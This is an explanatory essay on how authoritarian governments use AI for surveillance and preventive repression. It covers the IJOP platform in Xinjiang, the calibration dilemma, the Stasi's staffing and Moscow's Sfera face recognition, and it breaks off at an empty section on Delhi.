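# AI in the hands of authoritarian and totalitarian rulers, and technology that could resist them

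## Authoritarian rule, totalitarian rule and the problems AI could solve for a ruler

Digital authoritarianism is the use of digital technology by authoritarian governments to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. The term arrived with the internet, but the practice is older. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, count Nazi Germany's use of IBM technology to organise genocide among the classic cases. The newest technology in use is artificial intelligence (AI), which covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Governments now use it to recognise faces, pick out people for the police to question, and censor or write text. Sania and colleagues think AI extends the reach of existing authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to tell who is responsible, but did not start any of them.

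Control has always been expensive. A ruler has to pay people to listen to telephone calls, open letters, write newspaper articles and police the streets, and has to trust them to do it. How much AI changes depends on the kind of rule and on which of the ruler's difficulties it can ease.

### Two kinds of rule

Authoritarian rule allows little political competition and places few checks on those in power, but it may leave much of private life alone. The political scientist Juan Linz gave the classic definition in 1964, based on General Franco's Spain, which was neither democratic nor totalitarian, the only two types of regime that scholars then recognised as stable. Linz and Stepan restate the definition in four parts in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*. An authoritarian government tolerates a limited range of political groups, though it does not answer to them. It has a characteristic mentality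 but no elaborate ideology. Most of the time it does not try to mobilise the population. Its leader, or small ruling group, keeps within limits that are formally vague but fairly predictable in practice. Linz acknowledges in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes* that the Franco regime had totalitarian tendencies while the Axis powers dominated Europe.

Totalitarian rule also tries to control private life, association and belief, usually through one party and one official doctrine. Stalin's Soviet Union is the standard example. In Linz and Stepan's comparison, such a government has destroyed almost every independent group, promises an achievable utopia, enrols people in many compulsory organisations and sets no defined limits on its leader's power.

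Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) made the most ambitious case that totalitarian rule was something new. Brooker's textbook *Theories of Non-Democratic Government* explains that Arendt found only two full examples, Hitler's Germany from 1938 and Stalin's Soviet Union from 1929, together with the Soviet Union's post-war extensions in Eastern Europe. The goal in both was "the permanent domination of each single individual", and the regimes used terror to reach it in stages. The secret police first destroyed real opponents, then people whom the ideology defined as enemies whatever they had done, and finally victims picked at random. Arendt put great weight on loneliness, because the people whom totalitarian movements could organise were those without normal social ties. Law offered no protection because, as *Origins* describes it, these rulers claimed a legitimacy higher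 than any written statute.

In *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, the political scientists Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965) instead listed six traits that support one another: an elaborate ideology, a single mass party, a system of terror, near-complete control of mass communication, similar control of weapons, and central direction of the economy. Brooker points out that they thought four of the six had a technological side. In *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969) describe totalitarian dictatorship as autocracy adapted to twentieth-century industrial society, so of the older theories, theirs bears most obviously on AI.

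Both theories lost ground from the 1960s. Terror declined in the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953, and "totalitarian" had become a term of abuse in Cold War politics. Linz and Stepan still use the word, but for few countries. Using a yearly rating of political rights and civil liberties, they find that only nine of 125 non-democratic countries received the worst possible score in every year from 1978 to 1987. The other 116 would all have to count as authoritarian, which is too varied a group to be useful, so they add further types, including a "post-totalitarian" one for most of the later Soviet-type states. Even at its height, total control was only partly achieved. According to a study that Brooker quotes, local Nazi leaders could make townspeople attend meetings and "pretend enthusiasm", but both sides largely understood that it was a charade.

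### Authoritarian practices under elected governments

An elected government can do some of the same things as an authoritarian one, so classifying whole countries by type misses some authoritarian behaviour. In *We Should Worry About Authoritarian Practices, Not Just Populist Leaders*, Glasius instead defines an authoritarian practice as an organised pattern of actions that lets those in control escape accountability to the people they control, by cutting off those people's access to information, silencing them, or both.

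Because Glasius requires a pattern, Donald Trump's boast of a record crowd at his first inauguration does not qualify, since it was neither sustained nor consequential enough. The claim that millions of illegal migrants had voted in the American presidential election does qualify, because Trump, a spokesman and a senior adviser all repeated it and it led to an official investigation under the vice-president. Glasius also gives an example unrelated to populism, the United States National Security Agency (NSA)'s collection of data on a huge scale under more than one president. Glasius regards the intrusion into privacy as more illiberal than authoritarian, but classes the programme as an authoritarian practice because of the secrecy and false statements around it. In 2013, for example, the director of national intelligence falsely told Congress that the government did not wittingly collect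 data on millions of Americans.

AI fits this way of thinking quite well. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and expected the features that enable abuse to vary significantly with the type of government. They found the same features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations: official records that the police could put to new uses, gaps in regulation, and human supervisors who provided little real oversight. This shows that a country's type of government is a poor guide to what its software could do, although six cases, chosen partly because public documents existed, cannot show how common the pattern is.

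### Learning what people think

In late 1989 the Romanian communist leader Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped on to a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had assembled, and the crowd jeered. Video shows his shock, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the scene to introduce a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe named in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell the ruler what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a dictator with more power has more reason to be afraid.

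Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, describes the same silence from the citizen's side as preference falsification, which means stating in public a political preference that differs from the one held in private. One person's voice hardly affects who governs, so people weigh the personal rewards and punishments of speaking out against the discomfort of living a lie. While the opposition looks weak, most people lie, and everyone, including the regime's opponents, misjudges how stable the regime is. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA concluded in a study that the country was an island of stability. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put it down.

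Whether fear really makes a ruler less secure is another matter, and Gehlbach and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out. In the model, a popular ruler always sees signs of support. An unpopular ruler sees them too with some probability *q*, which rises with repression, because frightened people cheer. If *p* is the chance, before anyone cheers, that the ruler is popular, then the chance after the cheering is

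*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

Suppose a ruler has a 30 per cent chance of being popular. If discontented people would fake support only one time in ten, a cheering crowd raises that chance to 81 per cent. If they would fake it nine times in ten, the crowd raises it only to 32 per cent, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

The ruler must then decide whether to call out the security forces, which costs money and may be unnecessary. Under mild repression the cheering is believable, the opposition stays at home and the ruler faces no dilemma. Under very heavy repression the forces are already on the payroll, so the ruler calls them out every time and survives. The ruler is in danger at levels of repression between these two, where an already doubtful ruler trusts the applause but the opposition does not. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceauşescu roughly there. So Wintrobe's conclusion does not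 hold in general. This result comes from a simplified model, not from measurements of real dictatorships, but it shows more exactly how ignorance harms a ruler, who either spends money needlessly or, sometimes, loses power.

The AI technique most relevant to this is the language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A system that does this well enough can read, write and converse. An official can give it a million private messages and ask it in ordinary language to, for instance, mark every complaint about the government and sort the complaints by district. Earlier software searched for fixed keywords and missed irony and code words, and human readers were slow. In the model above, the ruler and the opposition are assumed to see the same public signs. That assumption would no longer hold for a ruler with such a tool, who would know how many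 people were angry when the angry people themselves did not.

However, the software can only read what people write, and people write differently when they expect to be monitored. Gehlbach and colleagues assume this happens even in conversations between old acquaintances. Reading private text should therefore help a ruler most where people believe their messages are private, and the advantage may shrink as they learn otherwise.

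### Stopping people from acting together

Private anger is harmless to a ruler as long as each angry person stays at home. Kuran's theory explains why that can change very fast. In a group of ten people who all dislike the government, suppose one will protest alone, two will join once two others are out, and the remaining seven will join once three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others are out, respectively. Only one person protests, and the government looks safe. Then one of the two who were waiting for two others has a bad encounter with a policeman and becomes willing to join a single protester. That makes two protesters, which brings out a third, then a fourth, until all ten are on the street. Nobody's opinion of the government has changed much. A ruler who understands this will concentrate on the first few protesters and on preventing anyone else from seeing them.

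Face recognition can make people less willing to be the first to protest. The software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It compares the list with those of stored faces, such as faces from identity cards, and scores each comparison for similarity. If a score passes the operator's threshold, the system reports a match. A large crowd used to offer some anonymity, since the police could arrest or name only a few of those present. With cameras and a good database, they can identify people from the recording afterwards and visit them at home. In the example of the ten, somebody who would have joined after seeing one protester may now wait until there are five.

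Risk scores serve preventive repression, which means acting against people before they protest or organise. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something. To make one, engineers usually give a program records of past cases in which the outcome is known. The program works out which details (age, travel, contacts, purchases) went along with that outcome and how much weight each should carry, then applies the weights to everybody else. Some systems instead use weights or rules that officials have written. Either way, somebody must set a threshold, the score at which the system flags a person. Any threshold produces both false positives, which are flagged people who are no threat, and false negatives, which are threats the system misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

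Even an accurate system can flag mostly harmless people when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose a country of 16 million people contains 1,600 serious organisers of protest, and a system catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 1,440 organisers and about 160,000 other people, so more than 99 in every 100 on the list are harmless. A ruler might be content with a list that a court concerned with guilt would throw out, because 160,000 frightened people and their relatives are also less likely to join a march. Sania and colleagues note that in practice the definition of suspicion can stretch to cover protesters in general or an entire ethnic or religious minority. Better prediction would then hardly address the problem.

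A ruler can also use language models to hinder coordination among opponents. The models can find and delete a call to assemble, even a veiled one, before many people have read it, and they can write any number of posts that make discontented people feel alone. In Kuran's terms, both uses reduce how large people expect the opposition to be.

### Paying and trusting the enforcers

All of this has traditionally required people, who want wages and may change sides. Gehlbach and colleagues cite earlier work on a "punisher's dilemma", in which a ruler must give enforcers more as the threat they face grows, until the ruler's own threats may stop being believable.

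Communist East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows how many people thorough surveillance required. It had 91,015 full-time employees on 31 October 1989, according to Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, which uses the ministry's own personnel statistics. The Stasi archive, BStU, puts the number of unofficial collaborators at 189,000. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same figure for informers when the Berlin Wall fell, up from an earlier estimate of 174,000. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants, so the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 of them and one informer for every 85, or one of either for every 57.

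Only about half of the employees did intelligence or police work, even in a broad sense. In the 1980s guards made up 22 per cent of the staff, typists and other clerical writers nearly 7 per cent, and the officers who handled political cases 15 per cent. The staff grew by 123 per cent between 1968 and 1982, while tension with the West was easing. More visitors, diplomats and journalists meant more people to watch. The department that tapped telephones grew by 271 per cent, and the one that managed the ministry's own personnel by 406 per cent.

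By 1983 the economy could no longer support the Stasi's growth, and Erich Mielke, the minister, ordered a limit on hiring. He also cited the small number of young people coming of age and the security risk of so large a staff. Growth slowed from about 4 per cent a year to under 2 per cent, but did not stop until 1987. Even Erich Honecker, who led the country, may not have known how large the staff was. He later said that Mielke had put the figure at 35,000. Gieseke finds this implausible, and it may well be an excuse, but the records do not show what Honecker knew. The Stasi's large staff did not save the government. Citizens began occupying Stasi offices on 4 December 1989 and stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990.

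Software can now do much of the Stasi's daily work cheaply. Speech recognition turns telephone calls into text, a language model summarises the text and picks out passages of interest, face recognition follows a person from camera to camera, and officers use a risk score to decide whom to look at next. A ruler could therefore monitor people with far fewer staff, leaving fewer who might sell secrets or object on moral grounds. But a program that reads letters does not guard a building or arrest anyone, and it is a much larger claim that machines could replace human enforcers altogether. The ruler would also need engineers to build and maintain the software, and a few engineers with access to everything are a security risk too.

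### The same technology in citizens' hands

Diamond recalls in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that not long ago people hailed social media and related tools as a great force for liberation, before coming to see them as a threat to democracy and freedom. Diamond warns of a "postmodern totalitarianism", with China's digital surveillance as the vivid example.

The older hope rested on a sound argument, most of which comes from Kuran's theory. If revolutions fail to start because discontented people cannot see one another, then anything that lets them see one another is dangerous to a ruler. A phone video of a full square shows every viewer that the opposition is larger than they thought. Copying is also nearly free. *Beszélő*, the most influential underground journal in communist Hungary, appeared four times a year in print runs of 20,000, according to Linz and Stepan. Hungary was one of the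 most relaxed countries in the Soviet bloc. Anyone with a phone can now reach as many readers in an afternoon. Digital records also leak, as they did when Edward Snowden, a contractor, carried out the NSA's files. The public learned of the agency's surveillance, and within weeks President Obama had to amend earlier assurances.

Language models may add to this, since they let a small group translate testimony, search thousands of leaked pages or draft a legal complaint without paying a staff. This helps opposition groups, which are usually short of labour. But a government can generally get things that its citizens cannot, such as identity-card photographs, telephone companies' records and the power to switch the network off. Rulers switch it off even though doing so harms their own economies, which is some evidence that they still think an open network helps their opponents more than it helps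 them.

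## The policing platform in Xinjiang: predicting who is a threat

The best-documented case of preventive repression by computer is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, a region in the far west of China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The platform gathers records about people from many sources and flags those it classes as suspicious for officials to investigate. Officials then send some of them to camps for "political education". By 2019, credible estimates of the number of people in the camps were as high as a million. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the system, using purchasing notices that the regional police had posted since August 2016.

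The government presents all this as a defence against terrorism. Xinjiang had suffered violent attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Ürümqi, the regional capital. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

Most of what outsiders know about how the platform works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see what the app required officials to ask and record, but not how the central system chose its targets.

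### What the platform collects and flags

The platform collects much of its data without officials having to ask people for it. Street cameras, some with face recognition, send in sightings, and wifi sniffers pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, and the system also draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Gates at some checkpoints read the serial numbers of people's phones while people think they are only showing a card or their face. The authorities link all of this to each person's national identity number. The Intercept (2021) obtained a police database from Ürümqi and found that it also held millions of text messages and call records, along with banking records, informants' reports and biometric data from a public health-check programme.

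Officials gather the rest in person. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit households regularly. A related campaign that began in 2016 requires officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. The app prompts them to record a person's height, blood type, relatives, bank account, car colour, and religious and political status. They must also record whether the person uses any of 51 internet tools that the authorities consider suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online.

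There is also a list of 36 "person types" for special attention. Some concern religion, such as people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Most have nothing to do with religion or ethnicity. They include people who use an abnormal amount of electricity, seldom use their front door, know how to weld, or have given up their smartphone.

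The flagging seems fairly crude. According to Human Rights Watch, much of the system works by simple conditional rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), the English version of a confidential bulletin of 21 June 2017, contains the result of one such rule. It lists by district at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three times or more in less than two years. Three is a threshold, just as a cutoff on a risk score would be, and choosing two could have made the list longer.

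Other rules extend suspicion from one person to their relatives. Officials had to investigate the relatives of people who had left the country three days earlier or opened a new phone account. It is unclear whether the central system also learns patterns from its data, as the engineers' sales talk implied. The IJOP may well contain less AI than its reputation suggests, with face recognition at the checkpoints and a long list of if-then rules in the central system.

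### From a flag to a camp

The platform sends a flag to an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". If a household has used too much electricity, the message gives the dates and the meter reading. The officer goes to the house, asks why, and picks an answer from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. The app records where the officer files the answer and scores officials on the missions they complete, so their superiors can watch them too.

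Officers also use the flags at checkpoints. When the equipment recognises a listed person, officers can receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest. This limits where some people can go. After the police released Alim (a pseudonym) from a detention centre, Alim moved freely for a week until an alarm went off at the entrance to a shopping mall. The police said they updated the list every day and advised Alim to stay at home.

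Officials sent others to the camps, sometimes in very large numbers. Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), another leaked document in translation, covers four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" that week. After checking them, officials placed 706 in criminal detention and sent 15,683 to "education and training", together about two-thirds of those flagged. The authorities sent more people to the camps from one week's flags in part of Xinjiang than they claimed to have arrested as terrorists in five years.

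The reasons appear in a late-2018 spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Radio Free Asia gave to Human Rights Watch (2020). The leaker has not been identified, but Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list, and two experts on the region judged it authentic. Each row gives the date of detention, the batch in which the IJOP flagged the person, and a reason, usually in a sentence or two.

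One woman, whom the researchers call Ms. T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry records, to the second, four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number and her sister answered. Other people were listed for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones, travelling to another city, or being born after the 1980s and seeming untrustworthy. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for listing about 10 per cent of the people, but did not allege that any of them had committed, supported or planned violence. About four in five of that group were listed because of something a relative had done. The list covers only one part of one prefecture, and officials may have written down whatever reason the form required. Even so, the list is hard to reconcile with the government's claim to be targeting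 criminals "with precision".

Prosecutors and courts seem to have taken no part in these decisions. In one entry, suspicion that "cannot be eliminated" was sufficient grounds for the decision about a man.

### The platform since 2019

Public evidence from after this point gives little detail about the IJOP's rules and is mostly about who else used its data and what the police went on buying. By 2018 and 2019, officials were also consulting the IJOP to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan, they used it to choose politically reliable people for a programme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China. In January 2020, a purchasing document recorded a contract worth nearly 43 million dollars for a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. The supplier was CETC, the state-owned military contractor that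 built the original. It is not known how the police in Yinchuan use the system.

An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that American companies introduced predictive policing to China. The Denver Gazette reports from the same investigation that Landasoft, a former IBM agent, copied IBM's i2 analysis software and built on it a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM says it ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014, has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang since 2015 and has no record of selling them i2.

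*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study from the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) in Washington, used government purchasing records to show that police bureaus in Xinjiang and three other regions were acquiring biometric equipment with AI. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the Xinjiang records number 112,077 and run from September 2020 to April 2025. It also lists some of the official vocabulary in the wider collection, such as "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons". Earlier in the year, C4ADS (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in plans from 2024 and 2025 for Xinjiang data centres. The buying has clearly continued, but purchase records cannot establish whether the police still run the IJOP by the rules of 2017.

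### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that systems of this kind are less useful to a ruler than they look. Wherever the ruler sets the threshold for flagging someone as a threat, errors cause political problems, because false positives make harmless people resentful and false negatives leave real opponents free to organise. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that neither more data nor better engineering will remove it, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid notice, and officials manipulate the figures.

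Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 real opponents. With a low threshold, the system catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. With a high threshold, it catches 50 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Opponents missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
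| Opponents among all those flagged | about 1 in 112 | about 1 in 21 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 400 more opponents but wrongly flags about 90,000 more people, or 225 for each extra opponent. If more than one in 225 of these people becomes an opponent as a result, the country will have more opponents at large than under the high threshold. Anastasopoulos makes the same point with rounder numbers in Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, saying that a system that finds 100 genuine threats and 100,000 imaginary ones may turn some of the imaginary ones into real ones. People put up with authoritarian rule partly because they expect the state to leave them alone if they comply, and being wrongly flagged undermines that expectation.

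The claim that engineering cannot help seems too strong. In a population of 10 million with 1,000 opponents, a system that caught 95 per cent of the opponents and wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000 would yield 950 true flags and about 100 false ones. Few rulers would worry about the dilemma that remained. The better argument is that nobody is likely to build such a system soon, because it would have to learn from the few past opponents and predict the behaviour of future ones, who know about the system.

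Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the end of China's "zero covid" policy as evidence that the dilemma has real effects. Local officials had enforced lockdowns and other strict controls for nearly three years when protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Many demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor, and the movement became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash". The University of Georgia's summary, *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, blames AI-enabled monitoring that had flagged enormous parts of the population as possible risks.

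This is good evidence that a government can back down after restricting too many people, but weaker evidence about prediction. The health controls were supposed to find infections, not opponents, and the lockdowns would have angered people even if every test result had been correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain as a reason for the retreat. In their other example, officials in Henan province gave bank depositors false covid statuses to stop them from protesting over a banking scandal, and public outrage forced the government to scale back. This is also weaker evidence about prediction, because the officials gave the false statuses on purpose and no choice of threshold would have prevented that.

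### Does the dilemma bind in Xinjiang?

The argument assumes that false positives harm the ruler, but the authorities in Xinjiang behaved as though the harm was very small. Official documions said that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and in August 2017 the region's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, demanded surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps". An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that after an early period of arresting people for specific acts, every locality received a quota. Officials then rounded up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people who were lazy, and accused them of extremism. This is one person's account, but a quota would explain a lot about the Aksu list. Under a quota, officials start with the number of arrests and lower the threshold until they have enough names.

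The ratio of one in 225 is also based on the assumption that wrongly flagged people stay free to act on their anger. In southern Xinjiang, officials locked up about two in three of those flagged. Relatives who remained outside had to pass checkpoints where their own cards might set off an alarm. Nur, a former detainee, said this had happened to the family ever since the arrest. It is not obvious who could have produced the backlash. The zero-covid rules, by contrast, affected the Han Chinese majority in every large city, so people in Shanghai or Beijing who objected were objecting to their own treatment rather than that of a distant minority.

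Adapting to the system was also harder. Anastasopoulos says that people can escape detection by using coded language or changing their behaviour slightly, and that rulers therefore depend on a "panopticon bluff", the false belief that the state sees everything. The panopticon was a design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. In Xinjiang, many obvious ways to hide were grounds for suspicion. Giving up a smartphone, switching it off or borrowing somebody else's could each lead to a police visit. The police may have seen much less than people feared, but people were detained in camps.

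So the dilemma, at least in its main form, did not constrain the government in Xinjiang. A government willing to treat a whole minority as suspect can set the threshold very low and deal with the consequences by force. Anastasopoulos might reply, perhaps rightly, that the theory concerns the long run and allows that surveillance works well for rulers at first. But mass detention in Xinjiang began about ten years ago, and the theory is difficult to test without some indication of how long the long run is. Some of the consequences did appear abroad, where Uyghur exiles spoke out and the United States sanctioned surveillance companies. Yet Kondi finds that two of those companies, Hikvision and Uniview, still make much of the equipment that Chinese police buy.

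The low threshold took a lot of labour, because each flag needed a visit, a conversation and a form. A colleague quoted in an official report said that staff had worked until their eyes were red. Officials who slacked could be suspected of disloyalty, which was especially dangerous for those from minorities. The official who described the quotas said in mid-2019 that everyone wanted to leave and nobody was doing the checks properly. If the system had lost track of a villager, staff would ask whether the villager had been working in the fields, wait for a yes, and enter it in the app. They rarely marked anybody as suspicious any more.

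This looks a little like the loosening half of threshold whiplash, though it came from tired officials and not from public anger. It also brings back the dictator's information problem, except that now the ruler's own staff tell their superiors what they want to hear. Similarly, Anastasopoulos says in the interview with Gultasli that regional officials play down signs of unrest and so spoil the data on which later systems will train. Xinjiang had far better technology than the Stasi but still sent out 200,000 visiting officials in addition to its police. Automation made it easy to suspect people, but somebody still had to follow up every suspicion. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), makes the same observation about China as a whole, where control still rests on neighbourhood committees, local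 party officials and community police stations.

Language models could reduce that burden. A program could hold the conversation about electricity by telephone, compare the answer with other records and fill in the form. It would not get tired or feel sorry for anyone. No public evidence shows that the authorities in Xinjiang have done this, but of all the system's tasks, it is the one AI has most clearly become able to do since 2017.

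### Patents, proposals and software in court

Police elsewhere in China also want to predict protests. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest*, which summarises research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project, describes a patent from the police academy in Fujian province for a system to spot "potential mass incidents", the official term for protests, strikes and riots. The system would combine sound sensors, cameras and official reports, look for unusual gatherings or rising tension, and alert the police. If it missed an incident, it would go back over the recordings to improve. A system that learned only from the incidents it missed would probably raise more and more false alarms, because it would get no correction when it flagged a harmless gathering such as a wedding or a queue.

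Other proposals are similar. Huawei has filed a patent for working out exactly where a neighbourhood worker took a photograph, and a government research unit in Jiangxi has proposed predicting incidents from data that portable terminals send in. A university in Chongqing has developed a system for watching petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. Its cameras and sound sensors are supposed to detect strong emotion in public offices and warn the police. Some designs treat long unemployment, homelessness or staying at home for more than seven days as signs of danger, much as the IJOP monitors whether people use their front doors.

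None of this shows that the systems work, or even that most of them have been built. A patent protects an idea, and a Chinese police academy may have several reasons to file one, including "AI+", a national campaign that encourages every part of government to adopt AI. It is unclear how many of these designs will go into full use.

The 206 System, by contrast, is in use. Shanghai's High People's Court developed it with the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and it is named after the date the project began, 6 February 2017. Police, prosecutors and judges share the software, which checks whether a criminal case file contains the kinds of evidence the charge requires and points out gaps and contradictions. It can also suggest a sentence by comparing the case with earlier ones, but the judge still gives the verdict. A Shanghai court first used the system during a trial in January 2019, when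 it transcribed speech and displayed evidence on a screen as the judge and lawyers referred to it.

The program's official purpose is to prevent wrongful convictions, and blocking incomplete files could help do that in a system where courts rarely acquit. The program could also make judges reluctant to depart from the sentence it suggests, particularly if their superiors can see when they do. Neither effect would have applied to the people on the Aksu list, because their detention apparently never came before a judge.

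## Face recognition against protest in Russia, India and China

In Xinjiang, face recognition was one of many sources of data on people whom the police suspected mostly for things they did in private. Police in Moscow and Delhi have used it against protesters, to pick out particular people in a crowd or at a ticket barrier. It is harder to tell whether this reduces the number of protests in a country. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from China, where researchers can count the government's purchases of the technology and, less reliably, the protests.

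### From a face to a match

Face recognition starts with enrolment, before any protest. An operator takes a photograph of a known person from an identity document or police file and runs it through a neural network, a program trained on very large numbers of labelled faces. The network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, often 512 long, called a template. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the distance between the eyes, because training only pushes the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and different templates for pictures of different people. The templates of everyone the police want to find make up the watchlist.

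When a camera films a crowd, the software finds each face in the frame, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and makes a template in the same way. It then compares the new template with every template on the watchlist. A common measure is cosine similarity,

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* and *b* are the two templates, *a* · *b* is what you get by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. If the best score on the watchlist passes the operator's threshold, an officer receives an alert, usually with both pictures.

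A face recognition score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. In February 2023 Russian police arrested Alexander Tsvetkov, a hydrologist, after software rated his face 55 per cent similar to a sketch of a killer from about twenty years earlier. He spent about ten months in custody, although colleagues said he had been away on an expedition at the time of the murders.

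False matches also increase with the length of the watchlist, because the software compares each passing face with every entry. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons, and six million passengers a day pass the cameras. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, the police get about 600 false alarms a day. With 100,000, they get about 60,000. Raising the threshold for a match would reduce false alarms, but the police would miss more of the people they want, especially in masks or bad light. A ruler can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping the list short, so face recognition is better suited to following a few thousand known activists than to catching everyone in a large category of suspects.

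### Sfera and the Moscow metro

Moscow has used it in roughly that way. Sfera ("sphere"), the face recognition system of the city's metro, went into operation in September 2020. A metro is a good place for such a system because passengers come through the gates a few at a time, in decent light and facing the same way, and there are police at the stations.

In September 2022 officers stopped Sergey Vyborov, 49, on his way to Aeroport station. Police had photographed and fingerprinted him at an earlier protest against the invasion of Ukraine, and had already detained him four times that year. He knew the metro was risky but was hurrying to his daughter's birthday. The officers told him that Sfera was tracking him for taking part in unauthorised rallies, then let him go. Masha Borak, who reported the case in Wired in February 2023, wrote that Sfera had led to the detention of 141 people in 2022.

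The case shows how the police can photograph a protester at the police station, add the photograph to the watchlist, and then use it to stop that person on any metro journey and take them to a police office. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases for an investigation published in March 2023 and found that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most of those arrests came in 2021, after the people had demonstrated. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the police began to use the cameras to stop people before they could protest, and on Russia Day that June they detained dozens of passengers in the metro.

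141 is a tiny number for a city of about 13 million, but it leaves out everyone who stopped using the metro or stayed at home. It also matters who the police held. In Kuran's example of ten discontented citizens, nine wait for somebody else to go first. A watchlist of people who have protested before is roughly a list of those who go first, so the police need only hold them for an afternoon to keep a protest from starting.

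### Glukhin v. Russia

The leading legal case arose before Sfera's launch, when some metro cameras already had face recognition. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the charge. The next day the police anti-extremism unit found pictures of the journey on Telegram. Within a week officers stopped Glukhin in the metro and, by his account, said that face recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 280 euros at the time) for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration with a "quickly assembled object".

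Glukhin could not prove that the police had used the software, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. On 4 July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly, the government had not explicitly denied it, and there were many reports of similar cases. The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and to freedom of expression.

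The court distinguished between two uses of face recognition. The police had apparently used it first to identify Glukhin from the Telegram pictures, and then live to find and arrest him in the metro. The court considered the live search particularly intrusive. Russian law set almost no limits on either use, and Glukhin's offence was minor and had endangered nobody. The court did not rule out face recognition in general, but it called for detailed rules and strong safeguards. It left open how the police may use the technology against serious crime.

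The judgment did little for Russian protesters. The court awarded Glukhin 9,800 euros in damages, but Russia had left the Council of Europe, the body to which the court belongs, in 2022 and no longer carries out the court's judgments. The ruling matters more in the 46 remaining member countries, where other people can rely on it. The European Union has separately passed legislation that limits police use of face recognition.

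### Delhi in 2026

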